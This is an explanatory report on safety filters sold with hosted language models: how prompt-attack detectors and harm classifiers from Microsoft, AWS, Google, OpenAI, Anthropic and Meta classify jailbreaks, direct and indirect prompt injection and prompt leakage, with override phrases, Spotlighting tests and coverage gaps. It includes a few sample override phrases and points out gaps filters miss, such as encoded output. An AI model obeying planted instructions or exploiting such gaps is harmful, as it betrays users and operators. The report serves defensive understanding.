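# Prompt-attack and harm filters in cloud language model services: what they catch and what they miss

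## What safety filters in hosted model services are

Most companies that build on a large language model rent access to it from a host that runs it: Microsoft, Amazon, Google or a model developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Their software sends text to the host over the internet and gets text back. These hosts also offer safety filters. A safety filter is a check, separate from the language model, that examines a prompt or a response and can flag or block it. Vendors often call this a guardrail, but that word can also mean a set of checks together with their settings.

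Two types of filter deal with attacks and harmful content. A prompt-attack detector looks for attempts to override the model's instructions (prompt injection) or to make the model produce content it was trained to refuse (a jailbreak). A harm classifier scores text or images for categories such as violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. Hosts also sell filters that mask personal data, stop a chatbot from discussing topics the customer has banned, or check an answer against a source document.

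A text can trigger a harm filter without triggering a prompt-attack filter, or the reverse. For example, a polite request for help with hurting a neighbour is harmful but contains no prompt attack. A prompt that persuades a bank's chatbot to ignore its instructions and write limericks is an attack, even though the result is harmless.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a ferry company runs a help chatbot on a hosted model, and a passenger asks whether he may bring a hunting rifle aboard. The company's application sends the model a prompt made up of three pieces of text. The first is the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which tell the model to answer questions about ferries and little else. The second is the passenger's message. The model does not know the company's baggage rules, so the application also looks up the relevant page and adds it as the third piece.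 If the application searches the open web for such pages, a stranger may have written the one it adds.

The input filter reads the prompt, or whichever parts of it the customer has chosen to have checked. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes the process on Bedrock, the model-hosting service of Amazon's cloud division. The guardrail checks the input against all the policies the customer has configured at the same time, to reduce delay. If a policy triggers, the user gets a message that the customer chose in advance, and Bedrock discards the model's run. Otherwise, the guardrail checks the model's answer too. Bedrock then passes the answer on unchanged, replaces it with a prepared message or masks the personal data in it. The customer pays only for the input check if the prompt is blocked, but for both checks and the model's answer if the answer is blocked.

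The rifle question ought to pass. But it does mention a weapon, and a harm classifier on a strict enough setting might stop it.

Other hosts' filters work in broadly the same way but differ in what the application gets back. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a blocked prompt returns an error, while a blocked answer returns a response, usually empty, with a note that the content filter ended it. If the application streams the answer, showing it piece by piece as the model writes, the service keeps sending segments until the filter detects something, so the user may have read part of the reply before it stops. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, Google's Model Armor filter, which customers can also use with models on other clouds, may send the model a sanitized version of the prompt instead of the original.

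OpenAI's moderation service leaves blocking to the customer. OpenAI's *Moderation* describes a workflow in which the model generates its answer as usual and the application reads the moderation scores before deciding whether to show it. When the application streams the answer, the scores arrive only after the answer is finished, so the user may already have read much of it.

Filters can also fail. If Microsoft's filtering system is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering, and the only sign is an error message in the response data. An application that doesn't check for this message will show unfiltered text. This default is sensible for a ferry company's help desk, where it is better to keep answering, but Microsoft also applies it to a children's homework app, where it is a poor choice.

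An agent is a model that can call tools such as a search engine or a mail program, so filters can check text at more points. Microsoft lists four for agents: the user's input, the tool call the agent proposes, the tool's response and the final output. As of October 2026, it still labels the two tool checks as previews.

### Filters and the model's own refusal

A safety filter is a separate program from the model and writes no part of the response. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes the filters for Gemini, Google's family of models, as a barrier that does not directly influence the model's behaviour. When one of them blocks a response, it empties the response's text field and gives the model no feedback. A model can also refuse without a filter, because it has been trained to turn down some requests. If a ferry passenger asked how to smuggle a rifle past security staff,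 for example, the model might well decline, and the refusal would be ordinary text from the same network that would otherwise have written the answer.

The case for adding a filter is that it is separate from the model. A jailbreak works by getting the model that reads it to comply. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* acknowledges that motivated attackers may still get past Gemini's built-in safety, and recommends relying on the default settings alone only where nobody expects malicious input. It calls the configurable filters "an independent layer from the model" and concludes that they are "robust against jailbreaks". Their independence does help, because they read only the response and never see an attacker's persuasive wording in the prompt. But independence alone doesn't make them robust, because they can still misjudge the response, and Google Cloud lists missed harmful content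 among their drawbacks.

Refusals by the model have some advantages over filters. The model normally receives the conversation so far, whereas Model Armor inspects each prompt and response separately, without the earlier turns. The model can also refuse a request that fits none of a filter's categories, or help with the harmless part of a request and decline the rest. However, refusals have no strictness setting like a filter's. To make the model stricter, a developer has to write instructions, which Google Cloud warns the model may not follow.

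How much protection a filter adds to the model's own refusals depends on whether the two fail on the same prompts. Suppose the model complies with 10 of every 100 jailbreaks and the filter misses 10 of every 100. If the failures are independent, about one jailbreak in 100 gets past both. If both fail on the same 10 prompts, all 10 get through and the filter adds no protection. Multiplying the two miss rates therefore probably underestimates how many jailbreaks succeed, since an unusual prompt that causes one model to fail may well cause another to fail.

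From the outside, it can be hard to tell whether the model or a filter stopped a request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists six Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, with safety classifiers that can decline a request. When a classifier does this, the service returns a normal response with the stop reason "refusal", even though the model itself didn't refuse. The developer can usually still get an answer by sending the same request to another Claude model. Classifiers can also cut off a reply while it streams, and Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes the same stop reason in that case for every model since Claude 4.

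When some of Anthropic's classifiers detect that a user may be seeking spam or malware, Anthropic can automatically add instructions to Claude's system prompt to steer the reply. OpenAI warns that a filter may also flag a model's refusal because it discusses the harmful request. A test that only counts failed attacks doesn't separate the filter's effects from the model's.

### Scores and error rates

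A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. Engineers train it on many examples labeled "violent" or "not violent", for instance, and adjust it until its outputs mostly match the labels. It can then label new text, though it may get the label wrong. Microsoft uses graded classifiers for harm, which rate text as safe, low, medium or high severity, and yes-or-no classifiers for jailbreaks.

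A developer can also use an ordinary language model as a filter by instructing it to answer only "safe" or "unsafe". Google Cloud suggests a second call to a fast, cheap Gemini model, and Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* suggests Claude Haiku 5.5. Haiku 5.5 has its own safety classifiers, which may block the suspicious text before the model can assess it. Anthropic advises treating such a block as a "harmful" result.

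The label is usually based on a numerical score. OpenAI defines this score as the classifier's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the content belongs to a category. In OpenAI's example, its moderation model scores a single frame from a war film at 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and flags the frame as violent but not as graphically violent. The 0.38 indicates low confidence that the frame is graphic, not that the frame is mildly graphic.

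Severity is how bad the content is if the filter has identified it correctly, and Google scores it separately from probability. In Google Cloud's sample of a blocked Gemini response, the text scores 0.95 for the probability that it is dangerous but only 0.43 for severity. A filter's threshold is the value at which it acts.

A filter's detection rate is the share of real attacks or harmful texts that it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Suppose the ferry company's chatbot receives 10,000 messages in a month, and 100 of them are attacks. If the filter flags 90 of the attacks and 99 of the 9,900 harmless messages, its detection rate is 90% and its false alarm rate is 1%.

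A filter that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages can still produce more false alarms than catches. If 100 of 10,000 messages are attacks, the filter flags 189 messages, and 99 of those are harmless. If only 10 are attacks, the same rates produce 9 catches and about 100 false alarms. The rarer the attacks, the larger the share of flagged messages that are harmless.

The detection rate and the false-alarm rate mean little separately, because a filter can detect 100% of attacks by blocking every message or avoid all false alarms by blocking none. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. If 100 of 10,000 messages are attacks, a filter that blocks nothing is right 99% of the time. Moving the threshold reduces either missed attacks or false alarms but increases the other. Google Cloud tells Model Armor customers that a lower threshold will catch more but may also produce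 more false alarms.

### Who offers what

Vendors often rename these products, so older tests use older names. Microsoft now sells its filters as guardrails and controls within Microsoft Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, though the classifiers still come from Azure AI Content Safety. Its prompt-attack detector is called Prompt Shields, and Microsoft notes that the part that checks users' messages was formerly called Jailbreak risk detection. Google turned its Vertex AI platform into the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform in April 2026, as SiliconANGLE reported in *With Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, Google brings agentic development and control* (2026).

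Amazon includes prompt attacks as a category in its content filters, alongside hate and violence, according to AWS's *Create your guardrail*. The table is current as of October 2026.

| Host and product | Prompt attacks | Harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: Prompt Shields and content filters in Foundry | Attacks by users; instructions hidden in documents | Hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm |
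| AWS: Bedrock Guardrails | Jailbreaks and prompt injection; attempts to extract the system prompt on the Standard tier only | Hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct |
| Google Cloud: Model Armor | Prompt injection and jailbreaks | Hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit and dangerous content; child sexual abuse material, always on |
| Google Cloud: Gemini safety settings | No category | Hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit and dangerous content, in responses only |
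| OpenAI: moderation endpoint | No category | Thirteen categories, including violence, self-harm and advice on illicit acts |
| Anthropic: classifiers built into the Claude service | Injections in screenshots, when Claude operates a computer | Requests in policy areas that Anthropic sets |

The last two rows need explanation. OpenAI offers customers a free moderation endpoint and also runs checks for its own purposes. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes classifiers, introduced with GPT-5, that look for hazardous information. *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* states that an automated check in those two fields can delay or withhold a response.

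Anthropic's built-in classifiers likewise enforce Anthropic's policies. Anthropic also checks screenshots for prompt injection when a customer uses the computer use tool, which is narrower than general prompt-attack detection. If the check flags a suspected injection, Claude asks the user to confirm before it acts. None of these filters does much to keep a customer's chatbot on topic, such as limiting a ferry company's chatbot to questions about ferries.

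### Who is responsible for what

AWS's *Prompt injection security* makes AWS responsible for the data centres, the networks and the Bedrock service itself, and makes the customer responsible for preventing prompt injection. It compares the problem to SQL injection, in which a careless website pastes a visitor's text into a database command and the database executes what the visitor typed. AWS supplies a secure database engine, but the website's programmers have to keep visitors' text out of the commands. Similarly, AWS supplies the model, but whoever builds the chatbot has to keep hostile text from steering it. AWS lists a guardrail as one aid, alongside input validation, regular security testing and giving the application only the access it needs.

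The comparison with SQL injection makes clear that Amazon's customers, like database programmers, must answer for a failure, but it overstates how well those customers can prevent one. Database programmers can rely on parameterized queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database never treats that text as part of the command. A language model receives instructions and data as a single run of text, and there is no equally dependable way to separate them.

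The other hosts also leave much of the work to the customer. Microsoft holds customers responsible for their applications' compliance with its code of conduct. OpenAI tells developers to treat moderation scores as signals for their own policy. Model Armor returns a result, and the service that called it must do the blocking.

The hosts differ most in their default protections. Microsoft filters prompts and responses for its four harm categories by default, and also checks prompts for jailbreaks. On Bedrock, the customer ordinarily creates a guardrail and names it in each request. The Gemini API's adjustable filters are off by default, which Google's *Safety settings* justifies by citing the model's "inherent safety". Only the API's protections against core harms, such as child endangerment, are always on.

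Some hosted filters change after a customer has set them up. AWS automatically updates the models behind its guardrails and recommends that customers keep testing. A guardrail that the ferry company tested in spring may therefore behave differently by autumn, even if the company changes no settings. Google, by contrast, does not change Gemini's configurable filters for a model version it has already released.

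## What counts as a prompt attack

Prompt attacks come in four common kinds, which differ in who attacks, where the hostile text sits and what the attacker wants.

In a jailbreak, the user tries to get content that the model is trained to refuse for safety reasons, such as instructions for building a weapon. In a direct prompt injection, the user writes a message to override the developer's instructions, for example to make a bank's chatbot write limericks. In prompt leakage, the user tries to make the model reveal its system prompt or other confidential settings. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party places instructions in a document, web page, email or tool result for a model to read while it performs a task for someone else.

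The user is usually the victim of an indirect injection. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) points out that the attacker's instructions run in the user's session with the user's credentials. The attacker can hide the instructions from human readers, such as with white text on a white page, but instructions in a plain text file also work. Microsoft (2025) treats an injection as a security vulnerability only if it does damage, such as leaking data or taking an action the user didn't intend. By that standard, a web page that only makes the model's summary rhyme is a successful injection but not a vulnerability.

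Whether a text is an attack often depends on where it appears as well as what it says. Hines and colleagues give the example of a request to transfer fifty dollars to a numbered account, which is an ordinary instruction if the user types it but an attempted theft if it appears in a document the user asked the model to summarise. They also describe "accidental" injections, in which a model acts on instructions written for human readers. For example, a ferry company's staff handbook might tell employees to email the harbour master whenever a passenger mentions a firearm, and a chatbot with access to the handbook and a mail program might send the email itself.

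### How the vendors label attacks

Microsoft sorts attacks mainly by who writes them. Its Prompt Shields detector checks for user prompt attacks and document attacks. In a user prompt attack, a user tries to get around the system prompt or the model's safety training, so the category includes both direct injections and jailbreaks. In a document attack, a third party hides instructions in outside material.

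Microsoft lists four subtypes of user prompt attack: attempts to change the system's rules, invented conversation turns inserted into a message, role-play and encoding. Document attacks include the same four, plus six that Microsoft defines by the attacker's goal. These are commands to falsify or hide information, gain access to systems, steal or alter data, disable the model, defraud the user and spread malware. Listing goals makes sense for documents because an attack in a document needs no trick, and a plain command to forward a file may be enough.

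Some of these subtypes are broad. Role-play covers personas that lack the system's limits and messages that attribute emotions, thoughts or opinions to the assistant, so a child who asks a homework app whether it gets lonely comes close to the definition. Microsoft's example of an encoding attack is a user who wants to talk only in URL encoding, the notation that web addresses use for special characters. AWS's prompt-attack filter is also meant to catch requests to encode the output. An encoded answer may get past a filter that can only judge readable text, though the request isn't harmful in itself.

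AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* defines jailbreaks, prompt injection and prompt leakage as kinds of user prompt. A bank customer who tells the chatbot to forget everything and become a chef is attempting an injection. One who asks it to repeat everything above his message is attempting leakage, which the filter detects only on the Standard tier. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025), customers on that tier must opt in to cross-region inference, which lets AWS check the text in another region. A company that must keep its text in one region therefore cannot use leakage detection. AWS also states that the Standard tier distinguishes jailbreaks from injections "on the backend", but the customer sets a single filter strength for all prompt attacks.

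None of AWS's three definitions covers instructions planted by a third party, although AWS elsewhere divides prompt injection into direct and indirect. A developer can still send text from tools and other outside sources through the same filter, as AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* explains. The definitions might therefore mislead customers about what the filter can check.

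Google Cloud defines prompt injection and jailbreaking separately but detects them with one Model Armor filter, which has one confidence threshold. Its definition of injection is the widest of the three vendors' and covers crafted commands that make a model ignore its usual instructions, reveal sensitive information or do things it wasn't designed to do. The definition doesn't specify who the attacker is, so it covers instructions hidden in a document. It also covers attempts to extract the system prompt, if the system prompt counts as sensitive.

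The table shows where each attack belongs. Google's labels are as of October 2026, and Microsoft's and AWS's are as of June 2026.

| Attack | Microsoft Prompt Shields | AWS Bedrock Guardrails | Google Cloud Model Armor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | User prompt attack | Jailbreak | Jailbreaking |
| Direct prompt injection | User prompt attack | Prompt injection | Prompt injection |
| Indirect prompt injection | Document attack | No label | Prompt injection |
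| Prompt leakage | No subtype of its own | Prompt leakage, Standard tier only | Prompt injection, as an attempt to reveal sensitive information |

A buyer who compares products by the phrase "prompt injection" may be comparing protection against different attackers. Meta, which publishes its own detector, uses the phrase for attacks through both user and third-party data.

The three vendors have no label for some ways of steering a model. If a stranger's web page falsely states that the ferry accepts loaded rifles in cabins, the chatbot may repeat the claim to passengers. The page gives the model no instruction, so it isn't a prompt attack under any of these definitions, although AWS warns that misleading content can distort an agent's advice. The vendors also have no label for accidental injections, because they all assume that somebody means harm.

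A plainly worded harmful request should also fall outside the definitions, but Microsoft isn't consistent about this. Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* suggests using the detector on a content-creation platform to block requests for hate speech or defamatory text. Such a request can be direct, with no attempt to override anything, and by Microsoft's own list of subtypes a harm classifier should handle it.

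### Building a detector

The hosts disclose little about how their detectors work. Microsoft says it trained the Prompt Shields classifier on known injection techniques in several languages and keeps updating it for new ones. AWS and Google Cloud's product pages describe what their filters catch but not how they are built.

The best stand-in for the hosted detectors is Llama Prompt Guard 2, which Meta released openly in April 2025. The hosted detectors may differ from it in size, training data and labels, but they share a common general design. *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak guardrails, describes trained text classifiers as a usual approach. These classifiers capture more complex patterns than hand-written rules and cope better with new attacks, but they typically need a lot of training data and computing power.

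Meta built its detector *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* from mDeBERTa-base, a small multilingual language model made by Microsoft, according to the detector's model card. The 86M refers to the base model's 86 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Meta then collected examples labelled as harmless or malicious. The harmless ones came from web text, users' prompts and ordinary instructions to language models. The malicious ones came from public collections of injections and jailbreaks, attacks that Meta generated, and its attempts to break earlier versions of the detector. The ordinary instructions are important because a classifier trained on data where only the malicious examples contained commands might flag every command.

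During training, the classifier gives each example a probability of being malicious. Meta measures its errors partly by cross-entropy loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the correct label. Confident mistakes produce a much larger loss than slight ones. For an attack, the loss is about 0.1 if the classifier gives a 90% probability of being malicious, and about 2.3 if it gives only 10%.

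Meta also penalises the classifier for being too confident about the harmless examples in its training data. Without that penalty, the classifier can fit those examples too closely and then raise false alarms on unfamiliar kinds of harmless text. Meta credits the change with a large improvement. At a 1% false alarm rate on English prompts, the detection rate rose from 21.2% for the first Prompt Guard to 97.5% for the second. The benchmark is private, so outsiders can't check these figures on the same data, but Meta drew the test prompts from different datasets than the training examples.

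The finished detector labels a text "benign" or "malicious". It should label a text "malicious" if the text contains an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions, even if the request is harmless or unlikely to work. By this standard, the message from the bank customer who wants a chef is malicious.

The first version of Meta's detector had separate labels for direct jailbreaks and indirect injections, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta later dropped the injection label because it found the objective "too broad to be useful". Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues explain in *LlamaFirewall* (2025) that the broader detector raised too many false alarms because it had no information about what the user wanted or what the application was for.

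In one of Meta's test cases, a user asks an agent to order Halloween supplies, and a tool result contains an instruction to start over and list the user's saved apartments. Listing apartments is a normal request, and it is suspicious here only because this user wanted Halloween supplies. Meta therefore offers a second, experimental check, AlignmentCheck, in which a larger language model compares the agent's latest action with the user's original request. This takes much more computing time than running a small classifier.

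It is unclear how much of this context the hosted detectors use. Microsoft advertises "contextual awareness" and claims that Prompt Shields understands the intent behind users' inputs. That would address the weakness Meta found, but the claim comes from an announcement and is hard to judge without knowing what the classifier receives.

### The banking assistant and the chemistry expert

Detecting an attack also requires knowing which part of a prompt the user wrote. AWS illustrates this with a bank's chatbot. In the system prompt, the developer tells the model it is a polite assistant that helps users with their banking information. A user then tells the model it is a chemistry expert that helps users with chemicals, and asks how to make an acid.

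AWS counts the user's message as a prompt attack, although it has the same form as the developer's instruction, because each assigns the model a role and describes the help it should give. A classifier that read the whole prompt, with no indication of who wrote each part, would have little basis for flagging only one. Flagging both would block every request, since the system prompt is always included, and flagging neither would miss the attack.

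AWS's solution is for developers to tag the user's text so that the filter checks only that part. On some Bedrock calls, untagged text gets no prompt-attack check. The tags identify who wrote the text but not what the application is for, and according to AWS, the filter doesn't evaluate the system prompt. If a student sent the same message to a chemistry tutoring app, it wouldn't override anything, but the tagged text would be identical.

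The message is also a jailbreak attempt if the model's safety training would have made it refuse the chemistry question. If the model would have answered without the bank's instructions, the user has only bypassed those instructions.

### Requests that resemble attacks

The vendors define attacks by their purpose. AWS refers to prompts "intended to" get around a model's safeguards, and Microsoft to users who "deliberately exploit" weaknesses. A classifier can infer purpose only from the text, and some innocent requests look a lot like attacks.

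Suppose a novelist asks a writing assistant to speak as a smuggler who obeys no law. She wants dialogue and isn't trying to change the assistant's rules, so her request isn't an attack under AWS's or Google Cloud's definitions. Microsoft's role-play subtype is harder to apply because it covers personas without the system's limitations. The sensible reading is that a lawless character is acceptable as long as the assistant keeps its own limits. If the novelist adds that the assistant must now answer anything she asks, her request becomes an attack. Microsoft suggests using Prompt Shields on creative-writing platforms, so its customers should expect many borderline requests.

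Suppose a user asks for an English translation of a Spanish sentence that tells the reader to disregard all earlier instructions. The user only wants to know what the sentence means and isn't attacking anything. But if he copied it from an email, its author may well have written it for a model to find, and the model might obey it instead of translating it. Microsoft's categories don't handle this case well because they pair user attackers with user prompts and third-party attackers with third-party content, whereas here a third party's words are in the user's message. Blocking the request would annoy the user, but there would be some reason for it.

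A security trainer who quotes a well-known jailbreak and asks why it works is a clearer case. She doesn't want to override anything, so her request isn't an attack under any vendor's definition. But her message contains words that a detector's training examples associate with attacks. A detector can learn the difference only if its harmless examples include enough quoted attacks, and Meta doesn't specify whether Prompt Guard 2's do. In tests, detectors have flagged harmless prompts that contain such words.

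The trainer's quotation can also become dangerous later if she saves it in a handbook that the company's chatbot searches, because the model may follow the quoted instruction. A filter that blocked that page would be useful, even though nobody has attacked the company.

### Spotlighting

Microsoft also offers Spotlighting, a defence against indirect injection that changes a document's appearance before the model reads it, so that the model can more easily distinguish the document from its own instructions. Spotlighting doesn't try to recognise attacks. Zarfati (2024) announced it as a prompt engineering technique when Microsoft launched Prompt Shields in March 2024. Microsoft lists Spotlighting as a way to prevent injections and Prompt Shields as a way to detect them.

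Microsoft's marketing has blurred this distinction. Microsoft later described Spotlighting as improving Prompt Shields' ability to "detect and block" attacks, and customers switch it on within the settings for document attacks. But Spotlighting produces no score or flag, and the technical documentation describes it only as a change to the document.

Hines and colleagues, who introduced the technique, tested three versions. Delimiting puts special symbols before and after the document. Datamarking puts a special character between all its words. Encoding converts the whole document to a notation that capable models can decode, such as Base64, which represents text as letters, digits and a few symbols. In each version, the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text.

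The test used 1,000 documents, each with a planted instruction to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised the documents without protection, it followed the instruction more than half the time. Delimiting cut that rate by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. These reductions are large, but the planted attack was simple and the models date from 2023. Chennabasappa and colleagues, however, describe the reductions from marking off untrusted text as modest.

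It is also somewhat unclear why Spotlighting works. Hines and colleagues designed it to give the model a continuous signal of where text came from. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that in experiments with a related version, which inserts a marker after every eight characters of an email, the benefit came mainly from breaking up the tokens, or chunks of text, that trigger the attack. If this also holds for other versions, marking works more by garbling the attack than by teaching the model to distrust the document, and it may fail against attacks that still work when garbled. The Google experiments didn't settle whether this holds for Base64, which alters the text far more.

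Microsoft's hosted version of Spotlighting encodes documents in Base64. As of June 2026, it was a preview feature, available only through the Chat Completions API and off by default. Microsoft doesn't charge for it directly, but customers pay for the tokens it adds. Base64 uses four characters for every three bytes, so a plain English document of 30,000 characters grows to 40,000. The number of tokens probably grows by more than a third, because a common English word is often a single token and its Base64 version usually isn't. Once encoded, a long document may no longer fit within the model's input limit.

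Encoding can also make the answers worse. Hines and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-Turbo did much worse on ordinary language tasks when the text was in Base64, while GPT-4 did about as well as before. They recommend encoding only for the most capable models and advise developers to measure its effect on their own tasks. Microsoft also notes that the model sometimes mentions, without being asked, that the document was in Base64.

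A customer who relies on Spotlighting alone also gets no warning of an attack. If a model ignores an instruction hidden in a supplier's invoice, the customer has no alert to investigate and may keep accepting that supplier's files.

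## What violence and harm classifiers cover

Each host has its own categories for its harm classifier, and two hosts can define the same term differently. For instance, a newspaper report of an air raid is violent content by OpenAI's definition but not by AWS's.

### Four lists of categories

As of June 2026, Microsoft has four harm categories. Hate covers attacks on people because of attributes such as race, religion, disability or body size, as well as harassment and bullying. Sexual content ranges from mentions of anatomy and romance to child abuse. Self-harm covers acts intended to injure or kill oneself, as well as eating disorders. Violence covers physical acts intended to hurt or kill "someone or something", as well as weapons, stalking and terrorism.

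Microsoft's definition of violence is broad enough to cover almost any mention of a gun, but Microsoft also grades each text for severity, and its filter never blocks text at the lowest grade, "safe". That grade includes hunting and the technical specifications of guns, so the ferry passenger's question about his rifle should pass.

AWS has five harm categories. Hate and insults both cover demeaning language, but hate is directed at someone's identity, such as their religion or national origin. The sexual category covers sexual interest or activity, including indirect references. The violence category is much narrower than Microsoft's. As of July 2026, AWS's *GuardrailContentFilterConfig* limits it to glorifying physical injury or threatening to inflict it. The same document lists the fifth category, misconduct, without defining it. AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content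 filters*, from the January 2026 documentation of its European Sovereign Cloud, defines misconduct as seeking or providing information about committing crimes, or about harming, defrauding or taking advantage of someone.

AWS has no self-harm category. A message from a suicidal user might fall under the misconduct category, which includes seeking information about harming a person, but that stretches the definition. AWS lets customers ban topics, so a customer who needs this protection could try banning self-harm.

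As of October 2026, Google Cloud's Model Armor has no violence category. It classifies threats against a person as harassment, and content that "promotes or enables access to harmful goods, services, and activities" as dangerous content. Hate speech and sexually explicit content have their own categories. Model Armor also has a filter for child sexual abuse material and references to it, which customers can't turn off. A child-protection charity could therefore have trouble using Model Armor with a chatbot that explains how to report such material.

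As of autumn 2026, the thirteen categories of OpenAI's moderation endpoint cover six subjects: harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The main violence category covers depictions of death, violence or physical injury, and a second covers graphic depictions. Threats fall under the "threatening" subcategories of harassment and hate. Advice on illicit acts has its own category, with a subcategory for violent acts.

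Some of OpenAI's categories work only on text. If an application submits an image without text, the endpoint returns a score of 0 for harassment, hate, illicit advice and sexual content involving minors, because it doesn't check images for them. A developer who doesn't know this could mistake the 0 for a very confident finding that a racist cartoon is harmless.

### Depicting violence, threatening it and helping with it

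A text can depict violence, as a war report does, threaten or praise it, or help someone commit it, for example by explaining how to plan an attack. These kinds of text differ greatly in how dangerous they are, and one that helps an attacker may contain no violent words. The table shows where each kind falls in each service's definitions.

| Service | Depicting violence | Threatening or praising violence | Helping someone commit violence |
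|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, text | Violence, at safe, low or medium severity | Violence, at medium or high severity | Violence, at medium severity, or high for planning an attack |
| AWS | No category | Violence | Misconduct |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | No category | Harassment for threats against a person; dangerous content for promoting harmful acts | Dangerous content |
| OpenAI | Violence; graphic violence | Threatening harassment; threatening hate; no clear category for praise | Illicit advice; violent illicit advice |

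An AWS customer who wants to stop a chatbot from helping violent people therefore needs the misconduct filter. The customer could easily make the mistake of turning on only the violence filter, which by AWS's definitions does not cover a plain request for instructions.

Model Armor's definitions leave a different gap, because they don't clearly cover a bomb threat against a hospital. The harassment category covers threatening comments "targeting another individual", but such a threat doesn't name an individual. It also may not concern anyone's identity, so the hate speech category may not apply either. The dangerous content category might apply if announcing an attack counts as promoting one.

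Microsoft relies on severity levels to separate these kinds of text, but the levels don't separate them cleanly. Medium severity includes both instructions for a violent act against a person and historical references to genocide that don't endorse it. If the classifier grades both as medium, no threshold can block the instructions and allow the historical references. Microsoft's "safe" level also includes history and education, so its definitions allow the same historical reference to be graded either safe or medium.

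OpenAI's division is the most useful of the four for a customer who cares about real-world harm. A developer can ignore the violence score to let war reports through and still act on the score for violent illicit advice. But this only helps if the classifier can recognise such advice, and OpenAI's own tests suggest that it is better at recognising depictions of violence.

### Five texts and the definitions that apply

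Suppose a journalist asks a model to shorten a report about shelling that killed fourteen people at a market. The report depicts death, so it fits OpenAI's violence category even though nothing is wrong with it. OpenAI gives a similar example of a war-film frame that its model flags as violent. No AWS or Model Armor definition applies unless the report quotes a commander's threat, because AWS's definition makes no exception for quotations. Under Microsoft's definitions, the report could receive several severity levels. Microsoft treats news as a safe context, but rates brief mentions of violent death as low severity and references to known mass shootings or terrorist groups as medium, even without endorsement.

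Microsoft defines severity levels separately for images and rates graphic injuries and death as high severity. A filter in a news application might therefore block a report's photographs even when it allows the text.

A crime novel might describe a detective finding a body and the killer phoning a witness to threaten her. Microsoft rates violent scenes in fiction as low severity if they don't glorify violence, and threats as medium, but it doesn't say which rule applies to a threat in a novel. If the classifier takes the killer's threat literally, it falls under AWS's definition of violence and OpenAI's category for threatening harassment. The description of the body falls under OpenAI's violence category. Model Armor's harassment category requires a target, and it is unclear whether a fictional witness counts as one. Microsoft suggests that creative, medical and educational uses may need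 a custom content policy, which seems right for a publisher.

A medical question is harder to classify because its meaning can depend on details the user leaves out. Suppose a mother writes that she found a bottle of painkillers open and asks how much would poison a toddler. Microsoft's self-harm category treats medical contexts, first aid and accidental injury as safe, so her question should pass. If she leaves out the toddler and the open bottle, she is only asking what dose is poisonous. Microsoft would grade that question as high severity if she were researching suicide, but nothing in the text would indicate that. None of the other services' definitions clearly covers the question without those details either.

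Blocking messages about self-harm can hurt the people who send them. One of Microsoft's examples of low-severity text is a message from a person who has thoughts of self-harm after a friend's suicide and asks for advice. A filter that blocked low-severity text would block this request. OpenAI has a separate category for messages in which people say they are harming themselves or intend to. An application could use this category to show a helpline number instead of an error message.

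Software engineers use violent words for harmless things. A "kill switch" turns off a program or feature quickly, and to "kill" a process is to stop it. Programmers call processes started by another process its "children", so an ordinary function might have a name that means "kill the children". No definition covers these uses, because nobody gets hurt. Microsoft recognises the general problem, and its examples of safe text include a message thanking someone for "a blast" and calling them "the bomb". The issue matters for coding assistants because AWS's Standard tier also looks for harmful content in comments, text strings and the names of variables and functions.

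The services' definitions differ in how clearly they cover a calmly worded request for dangerous help, such as a question about how to injure a neighbour without getting caught. Microsoft puts requests for advice on violent acts at medium severity, and AWS counts them as misconduct. Model Armor's definition of dangerous content fits the answer better than the question, since the question doesn't promote or enable anything. OpenAI's definition of illicit content also refers to content that gives instructions or advice, but its example is the phrase "how to shoplift", which suggests that a question can qualify.

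If the man asks only how a car's brakes can fail, without mentioning his neighbour, no definition clearly applies, because a mechanic could ask the same question. If he asks for help with a fake invoice, the request falls outside Microsoft's four harm categories, which cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm but not fraud.

OpenAI's definitions can also cover lawful help. As of May 2026, OpenAI's *Moderations* includes advice on "the procurement of any weapon" in its category for violent illicit advice. That wording would cover a sports shop's explanation of how to buy a hunting rifle legally. Under the narrower definition in OpenAI's moderation guide, the advice must be illicit and also mention violence or procuring a weapon.

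### Accuracy by category and language

Definitions describe only what a classifier is supposed to find. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives an accuracy figure for each of the model's thirteen categories. The document dates from June 2026, but the figures come from tests OpenAI ran when it released the model in September 2024.

The figure is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged texts that belong to the category, and recall is the detection rate. The curve plots precision against recall at each threshold. A perfect classifier has an area of 1, and one that guesses at random has an area about equal to the share of test texts that belong to the category.

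| OpenAI category, text only | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.950 |
| Violence | 0.875 |
| Graphic violence | 0.822 |
| Violent illicit advice | 0.725 |
| Threatening hate | 0.711 |
| Self-harm instructions | 0.673 |
| Threatening harassment | 0.637 |

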